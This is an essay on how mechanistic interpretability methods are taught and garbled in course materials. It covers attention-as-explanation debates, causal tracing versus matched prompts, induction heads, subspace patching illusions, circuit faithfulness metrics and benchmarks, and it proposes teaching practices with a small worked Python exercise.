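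The June 2026 blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* gives students a small example of the same gap. It describes a model that has to read one cell of a memory. Flipping the bit in that cell changes the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other cell changes it only about 0.5% of the time. The model clearly reads the right cell, but in its deeper version the attention maps no longer show a clear path from that cell to the output.

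In their talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), who were first authors on the opposing papers, agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They also agreed that attention is no longer very useful for explaining individual predictions, partly because transformers have so much of it. A LLaMA model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer produces about 160,000 attention patterns for a 100-token input. They still considered attention important for understanding how transformers work in general.

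Researchers now use attention mostly to form hypotheses. In a recent example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers identified three behaviours from one head's attention patterns, including one that links the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also treats attention patterns as a source of plausible hypotheses, but requires an intervention to show which components drive the output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the original argument. A fair rule for students in 2026 would be that attention shows which tokens a head reads from, but not how much that reading changes the answer.

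### Where models store facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the ROME study, Meng and colleagues looked for where a model recalls a fact. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and then restores clean activations. According to Zhang and Nanda's summary, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that the recall happens in the middle MLP layers while the model processes the last token of the subject. They then edited an MLP layer in that region to change the fact.

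The Northeastern course teaches a much broader conclusion. On 2 May 2026, its week 5 page read, "Facts go in MLPs, bindings in attention." A binding connects a property to something in the prompt, such as which of two people is tall. Northeastern University also describes factual knowledge as "highly localized". Heimersheim's *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers* calls the idea that MLPs store facts "folk wisdom". He adds that the facts seem to be distributed and hard to localise, and that a Google DeepMind team that tried to localise them wasn't very happy with its results.

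Teaching texts also disagree about which layers to examine. Northeastern's page gives layers 5 to 10, while *Anti-Patterns & Common Mistakes*, as it stood on 4 June 2026, recommends "mid-to-late MLPs". Zhang and Nanda place the original finding in early-middle layers, and their own noise experiment on GPT-2 XL peaked around layer 16 of 48. Layers 5 to 10 are near the start of that model but in the second half of GPT-2 small, so a student needs to know which model the numbers refer to.

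#### Random noise against matched prompts

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. They corrupted the subject either with random noise or by swapping in a matched subject, then restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token.

The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with matched subjects. Across the window sizes tested, the highest effect with noise was two to five times the highest effect with matched subjects. The main comparison kept the noise at three standard deviations of the token encodings, so the difference came from the type of corruption, not the amount of noise.

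The metric also affected the other part of the hypothesis, that the last subject token is special. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at that token across all layers and divided the total by the effects at the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio using the correct answer's probability | Ratio using the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matched subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

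When researchers swap in matched subjects and measure probability, the last token looks over four times as important as the middle tokens combined. When they add noise and measure the logit difference, it looks less important. A student using the same model and facts could therefore confirm or contradict the original finding, depending on the method and metric they chose.

Restoring several layers at once also made the peak sharper. When Zhang and Nanda patched one layer at a time, the peak was weak. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects, possibly because the layers work together, as in an AND gate, so no single one can restore the answer. When a chart is made by patching several layers at once, a peak at layer 16 therefore describes a group of layers, and a student who concludes that a fact is located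 in layer 16 is claiming too much.

#### Why noise might mislead

Random noise creates inputs that the model never saw in training. Zhang and Nanda checked whether this disrupts the model on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where the name mover heads normally put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After they added noise to the repeated name, the heads split their attention almost equally between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). When they instead replaced the repeated name with the other name, the heads attended as strongly as before, but to the name that was now correct.

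Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which determine which name the name movers ignore. This fully recovered the logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. They suspect that the noise also damaged other information sent to the name movers, which the restoration didn't repair.

Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, matched prompts gave a sharper peak than noise did, by a factor of up to four. Zhang and Nanda recommend matched prompts where suitable ones exist, but they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

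They also recommend the logit difference over probability, because probability can hide a component that works against the answer. In the name-swap experiment, the correct name had an average probability of only 3% in the corrupted run, so patching in a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which meant lowering the probability by at least 2.7 points. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by only 2.2 points, so they missed it using probability but detected it using the logit difference.

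#### Tracing and editing come apart

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, challenged the advice more directly by testing whether causal tracing predicts the best layer to edit. They found that it gave no useful guidance about which MLP layer to change when replacing an old fact with a new one. Edits could work well in layers where tracing had found little. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing results did relate to success, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

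Tracing identifies layers where restoring information brings an answer back. An edit can change the answer at one of those layers, but it can also work at a different one. Suppose an MLP layer in the middle of a model adds 3 to the logit for "Paris", and an editor changes a later layer so that it adds 5 to the logit for "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", although the middle layer still adds 3 to the logit for "Paris".

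Hase and colleagues' result undermines "so edit there" more than "facts are in MLPs", since it doesn't show that the middle MLP layers have no role in recall. The defensible version of the rule is that patching a group of middle MLP layers often restores a fact in the models tested, though how much depends on the corruption and the metric. The best layer to edit has to be tested separately.

Northeastern's page reflects part of the correction. Its section on designing experiments recommends minimal pairs, such as France and Germany, as Zhang and Nanda advise. But the section on factual recall still uses noise, as does the class exercise on locating how a model understands puns. A student could learn both the better method and the older conclusion from the same page.

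### Induction heads and in-context learning

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "Mr" again, the head attends to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that such heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts tokens better later in a text than near the beginning.

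"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents evidence that induction heads may be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers, and describes the overall case as preliminary and indirect. The paper reports strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but correlational evidence for larger models with MLP layers. For example, induction heads formed during training at the same time as in-context learning suddenly improved.

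Teaching texts have kept more of these hedges than they kept for the claim that MLPs store facts. In Nanda's glossary, induction heads "seem to underlie" behaviour such as translation and few-shot learning, and Heimersheim's list describes them as "maybe being generally responsible" for in-context learning. The shortened version, "induction heads drive in-context learning", omits both the hedge and the distinctions between model sizes.

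A more important change was that many people now use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task. For example, a model might be given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" and have to answer "slow". An induction head has nothing to copy here, because "fast" doesn't appear earlier in the prompt. To answer correctly, the model has to infer that the task is to give opposites.

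Function-vector heads are better suited than induction heads to tasks such as giving a word's opposite, because they write a representation of the task that later layers can apply to a new word. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt ablated both kinds of head in 12 language models and found that few-shot performance depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

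This doesn't refute Olsson and colleagues' original claim, because few-shot accuracy and better prediction later in a text are different measures. A head that copies names and phrases could considerably improve prediction of ordinary text but contribute little to a task about opposites.

Few-shot accuracy is also an imperfect measure of learning. NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research* describes a dispute between two groups. One found that models did about as well when the examples had random labels, while the other found that correct labels mattered. In a joint 2023 talk, researchers from both groups agreed that correct labels help, but argued that the examples mainly activate what the model learned in training. If so, removing a head could lower few-shot accuracy because the model no longer recognises a familiar task, without affecting its ability to learn a new one.

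The 2022 paper is still standard reading. *Anti-Patterns & Common Mistakes* lists it as essential, and *Interpretability* (Minneker, 2026), a lecture from a course on engineering with language models, includes it among the key references. Northeastern's week 5 page covers function vectors, but as an application of patching. A course could cover both kinds of head by teaching that induction heads copy repeated sequences, that function-vector heads appear to matter more for few-shot tasks, and that one kind may develop from the other.

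### Patched directions and dormant pathways

Researchers often patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of its whole output. A direction is a fixed combination of those activations, and researchers hope to find one that represents a concept, such as which name comes first. If patching a direction changes the answer as expected, this suggests but does not prove that the model uses that direction to represent the concept.

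*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a subspace can have the expected effect even when the model doesn't normally use that subspace to carry the information. The patch can do this by activating a dormant pathway, meaning one that could affect the output but normally doesn't.

One example is a model with three internal values, a, b and c. The input x is 1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. Both a and b are copies of x, and c is always 0. The output is a + 2c, so it doesn't depend on b but would change if c did.

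| State | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Corrupted run with the clean a | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run with the clean b | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Corrupted run with the clean c | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Corrupted run with the clean b and c | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Corrupted run, patched along the direction in which b and c rise together | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

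In the last row, the position along this direction is the average of b and c, which is 0.5 in the clean run and −0.5 in the corrupted run. To match the clean run, the patch has to raise the average by 1, so it adds 1 to both b and c. This changes b from −1 to 0, which has no effect, and c from 0 to 1, which adds 2 to the output.

The patch gives 100% recovery, even though the model computes its answer entirely from a. The direction passes the test because b varies with the input and c affects the output, but neither does both. Copying b and c in full has no effect, which shows that the 100% recovery is misleading. The patch also sets c to 1, a value it never takes on a real input.

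Makelov and colleagues also found this effect in language models, on both the IOI task and factual recall. They linked it to the kind of weight edit Meng and colleagues used, which could help explain why editing can succeed in a layer where tracing finds little. They didn't reject the method altogether, and gave an example from the IOI task where patching a direction worked as intended because earlier circuit analysis had shown where to look.

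In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also apply to explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, but credited the examples with moving the field forward.

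*Mechanistic?* describes the dispute as one about the word "illusion". One side uses it for a direction whose causal role becomes clear only when someone intervenes. The other sees such directions as a natural result of how the model arranges its representations, so it considers them informative about the model's structure.

The example above is an illusion by any reasonable definition, because c never changes. Real models are harder to judge, because a pathway that seems dormant because it stays constant on 500 test prompts might be active on others. A student can reduce the uncertainty by checking whether the direction varies on ordinary inputs, whether the part that varies is also the part that affects the output, and whether the patched values resemble any that occur naturally.

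Some teaching texts still end with the weaker test. Northeastern's recipe for function vectors has students add the vector to new examples and verify that it performs the function. *Anti-Patterns & Common Mistakes* suggests steering, which also adds a direction to the activations, to check whether a feature causes the expected behaviour. In the three-value model, adding 1 to both b and c in the corrupted run would pass either check. Both checks test sufficiency, but adding a test of necessity wouldn't expose the problem, because patching the corrupted value along this direction into the clean run changes both c and the output to −1. The student also has to check that the patched values are natural.

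### What helped corrections to spread

Jain and Wallace's correction probably spread so widely because it was easy to demonstrate and repeat. Two heatmaps with the same prediction show the point at a glance, and Jain and Wallace released their code. The code also helped with the reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who thanked them for making the experiments quick to reproduce and modify. But the counterexample became better known than the conditions under which it held. Someone who had only heard the paper's title would have no reason to rerun the code on a simpler network, where researchers could find better agreement.

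A replacement rule helps most when students can act on it. They can apply "Use a matched prompt" when setting up an experiment, and both Northeastern's page and *Anti-Patterns & Common Mistakes* teach it. Zhang and Nanda deserve only part of the credit, because the IOI researchers and others were already using matched prompts. The attention debate ended roughly at "It depends on the task and the model", which is more accurate than either slogan but doesn't help a beginner decide what to do next. Similarly, Hase and colleagues' finding gives students a reason not to rely on tracing to choose a layer, but no other quick way to choose one.

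A prominent author may help a rule spread, but these cases are only weak evidence of that. Nanda co-wrote both the study comparing noise with matched prompts and the study of dormant pathways. The advice to use matched prompts is easy to find in teaching texts, but two of the same texts still recommend the kind of test that a dormant pathway can pass. Nanda's prominence can't explain this difference. The advice about prompts was older and simpler, and nobody had published a rebuttal of it.

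Jain and Wiegreffe's joint talk is the best example of opponents agreeing on what their results meant. The organisers had asked researchers who disagreed to present together, and according to NLP News, the speakers met several times to prepare. Even so, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cited the 2019 paper with the memorable title when it warned about attention patterns just over a year later.

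## Practices that could keep errors out of teaching materials

The argument for changing how people write interpretability teaching materials has three premises: garbled rules are common, they lead researchers to wrong conclusions, and practices that take little effort would make them rarer. The contradictory texts compared earlier were hand-picked, so they show that garbled rules exist but not how common they are. The second premise is harder to support, because nobody appears to have taught one method from two versions of a text and compared what the students concluded.

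### Whether the missing details matter

The closest evidence comes from studies that vary the details that short rules leave out. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared how seven earlier studies removed or restored components and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the IOI circuit, which had kept 87% of the logit difference in the original study. The score rose substantially when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, and fell when they took replacement values from another prompt instead of an average. Some reasonable procedures gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

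Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 5.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 4.0 on the first and 1.0 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.75, or 91%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 80% and 200%, gives 140%. The IOI researchers divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages.

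The circuit can also change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new sets of prompts from the same pool and reran an automated circuit search on each. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number in at least one of them. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.561. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

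Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, Méloux and colleagues changed how the search combined scores and which replacement values it used. One version found 28 connections and the other found 10, and the reported overlap implies that they shared only three. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so error rate was no basis for choosing between them.

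*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that some of this instability is avoidable. With the paper's search method, resampled circuits overlapped about as much as with the standard method, or more. The paper also traced the worst scores on individual prompts mainly to the scoring formula, which divides by the size of the model's behaviour and so exaggerates errors when the behaviour is weak.

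Rephrasing the prompts was a harder problem. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no connections. Méloux and colleagues had found rephrasing less disruptive than resampling, with an average overlap of 0.799, but they hadn't tested this task.

These results support a weaker version of the premise, that details missing from short rules can change a conclusion. None of the studies isolates the effect of teaching. The researchers varied the procedures deliberately, and the earlier studies may have differed for good reasons unrelated to misleading tutorials.

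### What beginners gain from short rules

The exploratory notebook from TransformerLens aims to minimise the gap between having an idea and seeing a result, so that research can "feel like play". It recommends starting with one concrete example and checking afterwards whether the finding generalises. It also warns against confusion, where a student collects a lot of data without a hypothesis, and dogmatism, where a student clings to a wrong one. A long list of requirements before the first experiment could easily lead to confusion, or put the student off altogether.

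Experts can also work safely with a bad rule because they know what it leaves out. A researcher who calls attribution "correlational" will probably still follow it with an ablation, and will recognise a backup head when the two results disagree. If most people who repeat the slogan work this way, correcting it would improve the wording of papers but not their findings. But teaching texts are mainly for beginners, who are less likely to know about backup heads.

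Strict standards can also take a lot of time and work. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, although they describe the threshold as tentative. Repeating a ten-minute search 100 times would take almost 17 hours. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for circuit research, says that circuit discovery has rarely moved beyond a few standard tasks mainly because building clean and corrupted prompt pairs takes so much work. A course that required many more pairs for every claim might keep its students on IOI even longer.

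Most of this burden disappears if the requirements apply to written claims instead of experiments. Students could patch whatever they liked while exploring and supply the details only when they report a result. By then, the details are already in their code, and readers will rely on them.

### Stating what the experiment did

Miller and colleagues reduce an ablation procedure to six choices. A course could ask students to complete a template with these choices, the prompts and the metric. The last column describes the earlier experiment on the strongest name mover.

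| Choice | Possible answers | Name mover experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons, features | Heads |
| What the experimenter changes | A whole output, one connection or a full path | Whole output |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, noise or a value from another prompt | Zero |
| Token positions | All, or specific ones | Final token |
| Direction | Remove from the clean run, or restore in the corrupted run | Remove from the clean run |
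| Set | The proposed circuit, or everything outside it | The head itself |
| Prompts | Source, number and variety | Eight IOI prompts |
| Metric | Logit difference, probability or another score | Mean logit difference |

All eight answers fit into one 29-word sentence: "In GPT-2 small, zeroing the output of head 9 in layer 9 at the final token lowered the mean logit difference on eight IOI prompts from 3.55 to 2.92." Filling in the template therefore takes little work once the student has run the experiment.

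The template would help most with "denoising tests sufficiency, noising tests necessity", because that rule includes the direction but not the set. Miller and colleagues list four combinations of direction and set. The last column below adds the claim each combination would support under the definitions used earlier.

| Run | What the experimenter changes | Result that supports the claim | Claim about the circuit |
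|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupts the circuit | The behaviour breaks | Necessary |
| Corrupted | Restores the circuit | The behaviour returns | Sufficient |
| Clean | Corrupts everything else | The behaviour survives | Sufficient |
| Corrupted | Restores everything else | The behaviour stays absent | Necessary |

The two tests of sufficiency can give different results. When an experimenter restores the circuit's outputs in a corrupted run, components outside the circuit can receive those clean outputs and pass the information on. Corrupting all the connections outside the circuit blocks these routes, so it is the stricter test.

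*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, recommends comparing each result with the same test on random components. Removing any 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads will probably do some damage, so the damage from removing a proposed circuit means little without that comparison. It also recommends checking other behaviours, which would reveal components that matter to almost any task, such as GPT-2 small's first MLP layer.

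No study has tested whether a template like this reduces errors. It would catch missing details, but a student could complete every row correctly and still call a sufficient component necessary. An instructor would therefore also need to check the conclusion.

### Exercises with a known answer

A student who misreads a result on GPT-2 may never find out, because nobody knows the model's complete mechanism. With a two-input AND or OR gate, students can check their conclusions against a mechanism they fully understand. For example, a student who believes that denoising finds every important component can try it on an AND gate and see that it finds neither input. Such an exercise takes perhaps an hour to write and fits in a spreadsheet.

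Tracr models are more like real networks. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the student can compare a proposed circuit with the program. Even then, the correct circuit can depend on the experiment. Miller and colleagues discuss a compiled model that reports the proportion of characters so far that are "x", which is three-quarters after "xaxx". Its attention head uses the characters' positions, which are the same for every input.

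Replacing what the head receives directly from the input with its value on another text changes neither the position information nor the answer. Setting that connection to zero removes the position information and changes the answer. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not when values are swapped between texts.

Earlier researchers had missed that zero ablation and swapped values give different circuits. They tested three search algorithms that used or approximated swapped values but judged them against the circuit for zero ablation, and none appeared to recover the whole circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to score individual connections and judged all three against the circuit for swapped values. All three then recovered it perfectly. A good exercise would be for students to find both circuits and explain why they differ.

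*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers that are more realistic than Tracr's but still have known circuits. Each model performs only one algorithm, so students won't learn from them how to isolate a circuit in a model that does many things. These models suit a later week of a course, after students have worked through the gates.

These exercises let students catch their own misunderstandings, which matters for self-study groups that have no teaching assistants. It is unclear whether the lesson carries over to real models, since a student could learn the right answers for gates and still misread a GPT-2 chart.

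### What benchmarks can settle

A course author choosing which methods to teach might turn to the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, gave competing methods the same models, prompts and scoring, and kept some of the test prompts private. Part of the benchmark tests how well methods find circuits, using this measure of faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

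Each term is a logit difference, and "empty" means every component is ablated. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots the results as a curve. One score is the area under the curve, which is highest for circuits that perform the task as strongly as possible. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is lowest for circuits that match the full model.

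Harmful components affect the two scores differently. In the earlier example of four helpful heads and one harmful one, leaving out the harmful head gave a recovery of 133%, which would improve the first score and worsen the second. Researchers therefore have to decide whether they want to find the components that help with a task or explain everything the model does on it.

On average, the best method for finding circuits in the benchmark was a form of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, its distance from the full model was 0.03, where zero is best, compared with 0.42 for a method that looks for similar vectors without estimating causal effects and 0.75 for random circuits. This is good evidence that attribution patching is useful for finding circuits. The benchmark didn't test direct logit attribution, so these results aren't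 evidence about that method.

The benchmark can't show which kind of replacement value is best in general. Circuits found with values from matched prompts scored higher than circuits found with averages, but the benchmark also uses matched prompts to score all circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage and acknowledge that the choice of matched prompt largely defines the task.

A good score also doesn't prove that a circuit contains the right connections. Mueller and colleagues trained one model with a known IOI circuit and checked how often each method ranked a true connection above a false one. Patching every connection exactly succeeded only 28% of the time, worse than the random baseline's 44%, yet the same method had the best score on GPT-2 small, at 0.02. They suggest that the method may have done poorly on the known circuit because it used fewer prompts, or because it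 tested each connection separately, which can miss joint effects.

*InterpBench* calls its models a worst-case test, arguing that methods that fail on them won't give faithful results on leading models. The result for exact patching complicates that claim, because either a method can fail on a known circuit and still work on GPT-2, or it can score well on GPT-2 while identifying the wrong connections. Nobody can tell which is true without knowing GPT-2's actual circuit.

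The part of the benchmark that tests methods for locating specific variables has a similar limit. Methods did no better than chance at finding where Gemma-2 stores the carried digit in an addition. The methods may have missed it, or the model may add numbers without carrying.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used the benchmark and attracted four teams. One team improved its circuits by combining several scoring methods. Another discarded connections whose effect changed sign when it resampled the prompts. This worked well on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 the resulting circuit's distance from the full model was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching. Students should therefore learn to test a method on their own task, even if it tops a leaderboard.

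*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that these benchmarks test whether methods can locate components, not whether anyone can explain what those components do. It proposes a benchmark for explanations, built on the models from *InterpBench*. No benchmark yet tests whether a student who has run a patching experiment correctly draws the right conclusion from it.

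### Errata, versions and a shared glossary

A date on each page lets students check whether their notes are older than the current text. A list of corrections is more useful if it quotes the withdrawn wording, because people with old notes will search for that. An entry might read, "Corrected on 3 March. This page used to state that denoising tests necessity. It tests sufficiency." Such a note would have helped readers who had already learned the mixed-up terms from Heimersheim's list.

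Writing an entry like this takes a minute or two, but people using a copy won't see it. Anyone who adapts a page or notebook could add one line giving the source and the date of the version they copied, so that a later maintainer could compare the copy with its source. Software can prevent some errors, such as the misreported result in the TransformerLens notebook, by automatically inserting printed results into the text.

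A shared glossary would address a different problem, in which each text uses a term such as "causal tracing" or "noise patching" consistently, but the meaning differs between texts. The main risk is that an error in the glossary would spread to every course. Suppose ten courses each have a 10% chance of defining a term wrongly. If each course has its own definition, one will be wrong on average. If all ten use a single glossary with the same 10% chance of error, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that all ten are wrong and students have no other definition to check against.

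A shared glossary is better than separate course definitions only if more people check it or if corrections reach the courses faster. Courses get corrections immediately if they link to a definition instead of pasting it in. Somebody also has to keep the glossary up to date, which didn't happen with three terms in Nanda's. A new glossary should probably list each term's competing meanings and the texts that use them, because students will keep reading those texts.

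### Review by people who have to use the text

Independent reviewers can find a contradiction that the author has stopped noticing, such as one between a table and a closing list. A language model could do a first check at almost no cost. But judging by the psychology textbooks, reviewers who share the author's misunderstanding probably won't catch it.

A better review would test whether readers can apply what the page teaches. The author could give five beginners the text and the results of four patches on simple gates, then ask them to label each component as necessary, sufficient, both or neither. If two of the five label a component "necessary" because a denoising patch succeeded, the text needs work, even if an expert found no false statements in it. The test takes each reader less than an hour. It doesn't replace expert review, because beginners can't tell whether the answer key is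 right.

### Stating the mistake before correcting it

A "refutation text" states a misconception, explains that it is wrong and then gives the correct idea. Stating the misconception helps because people can read a correct explanation without noticing that it conflicts with what they already believe. Education studies have generally found that students learn more from refutation texts than from texts that give only the correct account. Most of that research covers subjects such as school science, and nobody appears to have tested refutation texts on interpretability.

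Most of the 15 entries in *Anti-Patterns & Common Mistakes* already use this format, giving a mistake, the reason it is wrong and a fix. In the entry on zero ablation, for example, a student sets a component's output to zero, sees the model break and concludes that the component is essential. The entry explains that the model may have broken because such activations never occurred in training, and recommends trying other replacement values to see whether the result changes.

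The format only works if the correction is right. The page's first entry warns against concluding that a head computes the answer just because it has the highest attribution score. The warning is sound, but the reason given, "Attribution measures correlation, not causation," is wrong, so readers who remember the entry will replace one mistake with another.

### One rule rewritten

A four-component network is enough to show what is wrong with that slogan. Its input x is 1, 2 or 3, and its output is A + B + C.

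- A copies the input.
- B always writes 1.
- C is a backup that writes nothing while A works, but supplies 75% of the input if someone deletes A.
- D also copies the input, but the output ignores it.

The output is a simple sum, so the attribution score for each of A, B and C is the amount it writes. D's score is zero. The table gives the results for an input of 2, where the normal output is 3.

| Component | Values for inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Correlation with the output | Attribution score | Fall in output if deleted, others held fixed | Fall in output if deleted, others free to respond |
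|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | Perfect | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | None, because it never varies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | None, because it never varies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1, 2, 3 | Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and D have identical values, so they are equally correlated with the output, but their attribution scores are 2 and 0. B has no correlation with the output but scores 1. Attribution therefore can't be measuring correlation. Each component's score equals the drop in the output when the experimenter deletes that component and holds the others fixed.

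A's last two columns show why the original warning was still worth giving. Its score is 2, but deleting it lowers the output by only 0.5, because C compensates. A student who relied on the score alone would wrongly report that the network depends on A for two-thirds of its output.

The corrected entry could read:

> Direct logit attribution measures how much a component adds to the score on this prompt, not correlation, despite what you may have read. If you deleted the component's output and held everything else fixed, including the final scale, the score would fall by that amount. In a real deletion, other components may respond, so claiming that the model needs the component requires ablating it first.

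The entry on the original page also gives three reasons why a high score might mislead. The first is that the head may be copying information that another component computed. This is worth keeping, because such a head does cause the output even though it didn't work out the answer. The second is that the head may only be correlated with the real mechanism. This should go, because a component that is only correlated, like D, adds nothing and scores zero. The third concerns backup circuits. C scores zero, so the text should instead warn that a component with a low score may still be a backup.

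The exercise needs only a few lines of Python:

```python
def run(x, delete_A=False, hold_C=False):
    A = 0 if delete_A else x
    B = 1
    C = 0 if hold_C else 0.75 * (x - A)
    D = x  # the output ignores D
    return A + B + C
```

Students should write down their predictions before they run anything:

1. A and D always have the same value. Will they have the same attribution score?
2. With an input of 2, what will the output be if you delete A and hold C at its normal value?
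3. What will it be if you delete A and let C respond?
4. Write one sentence about A that is true in both cases.

The correct answer to the first question is "no", but a student who believes the slogan will probably answer "yes". The outputs for the next two questions are 1 and 2.5. A student who expects 1 both times has confused the direct effect with the total effect. A good answer to the last question is "A adds 2 to the output when the input is 2, but removing A lowers the output by only 0.5, because C makes up the rest." The student can then repeat the comparison on GPT-2 small's strongest name mover, where the numbers are 2.99 and 0.63.

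Instructors could also use the same questions to gather some of the missing evidence about teaching. An instructor could randomly give half of a class the original entry and half the rewritten one, then compare the two groups' predictions. With 60 students, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of roughly 35 percentage points or more, so several courses would need to pool their results to find a smaller one.
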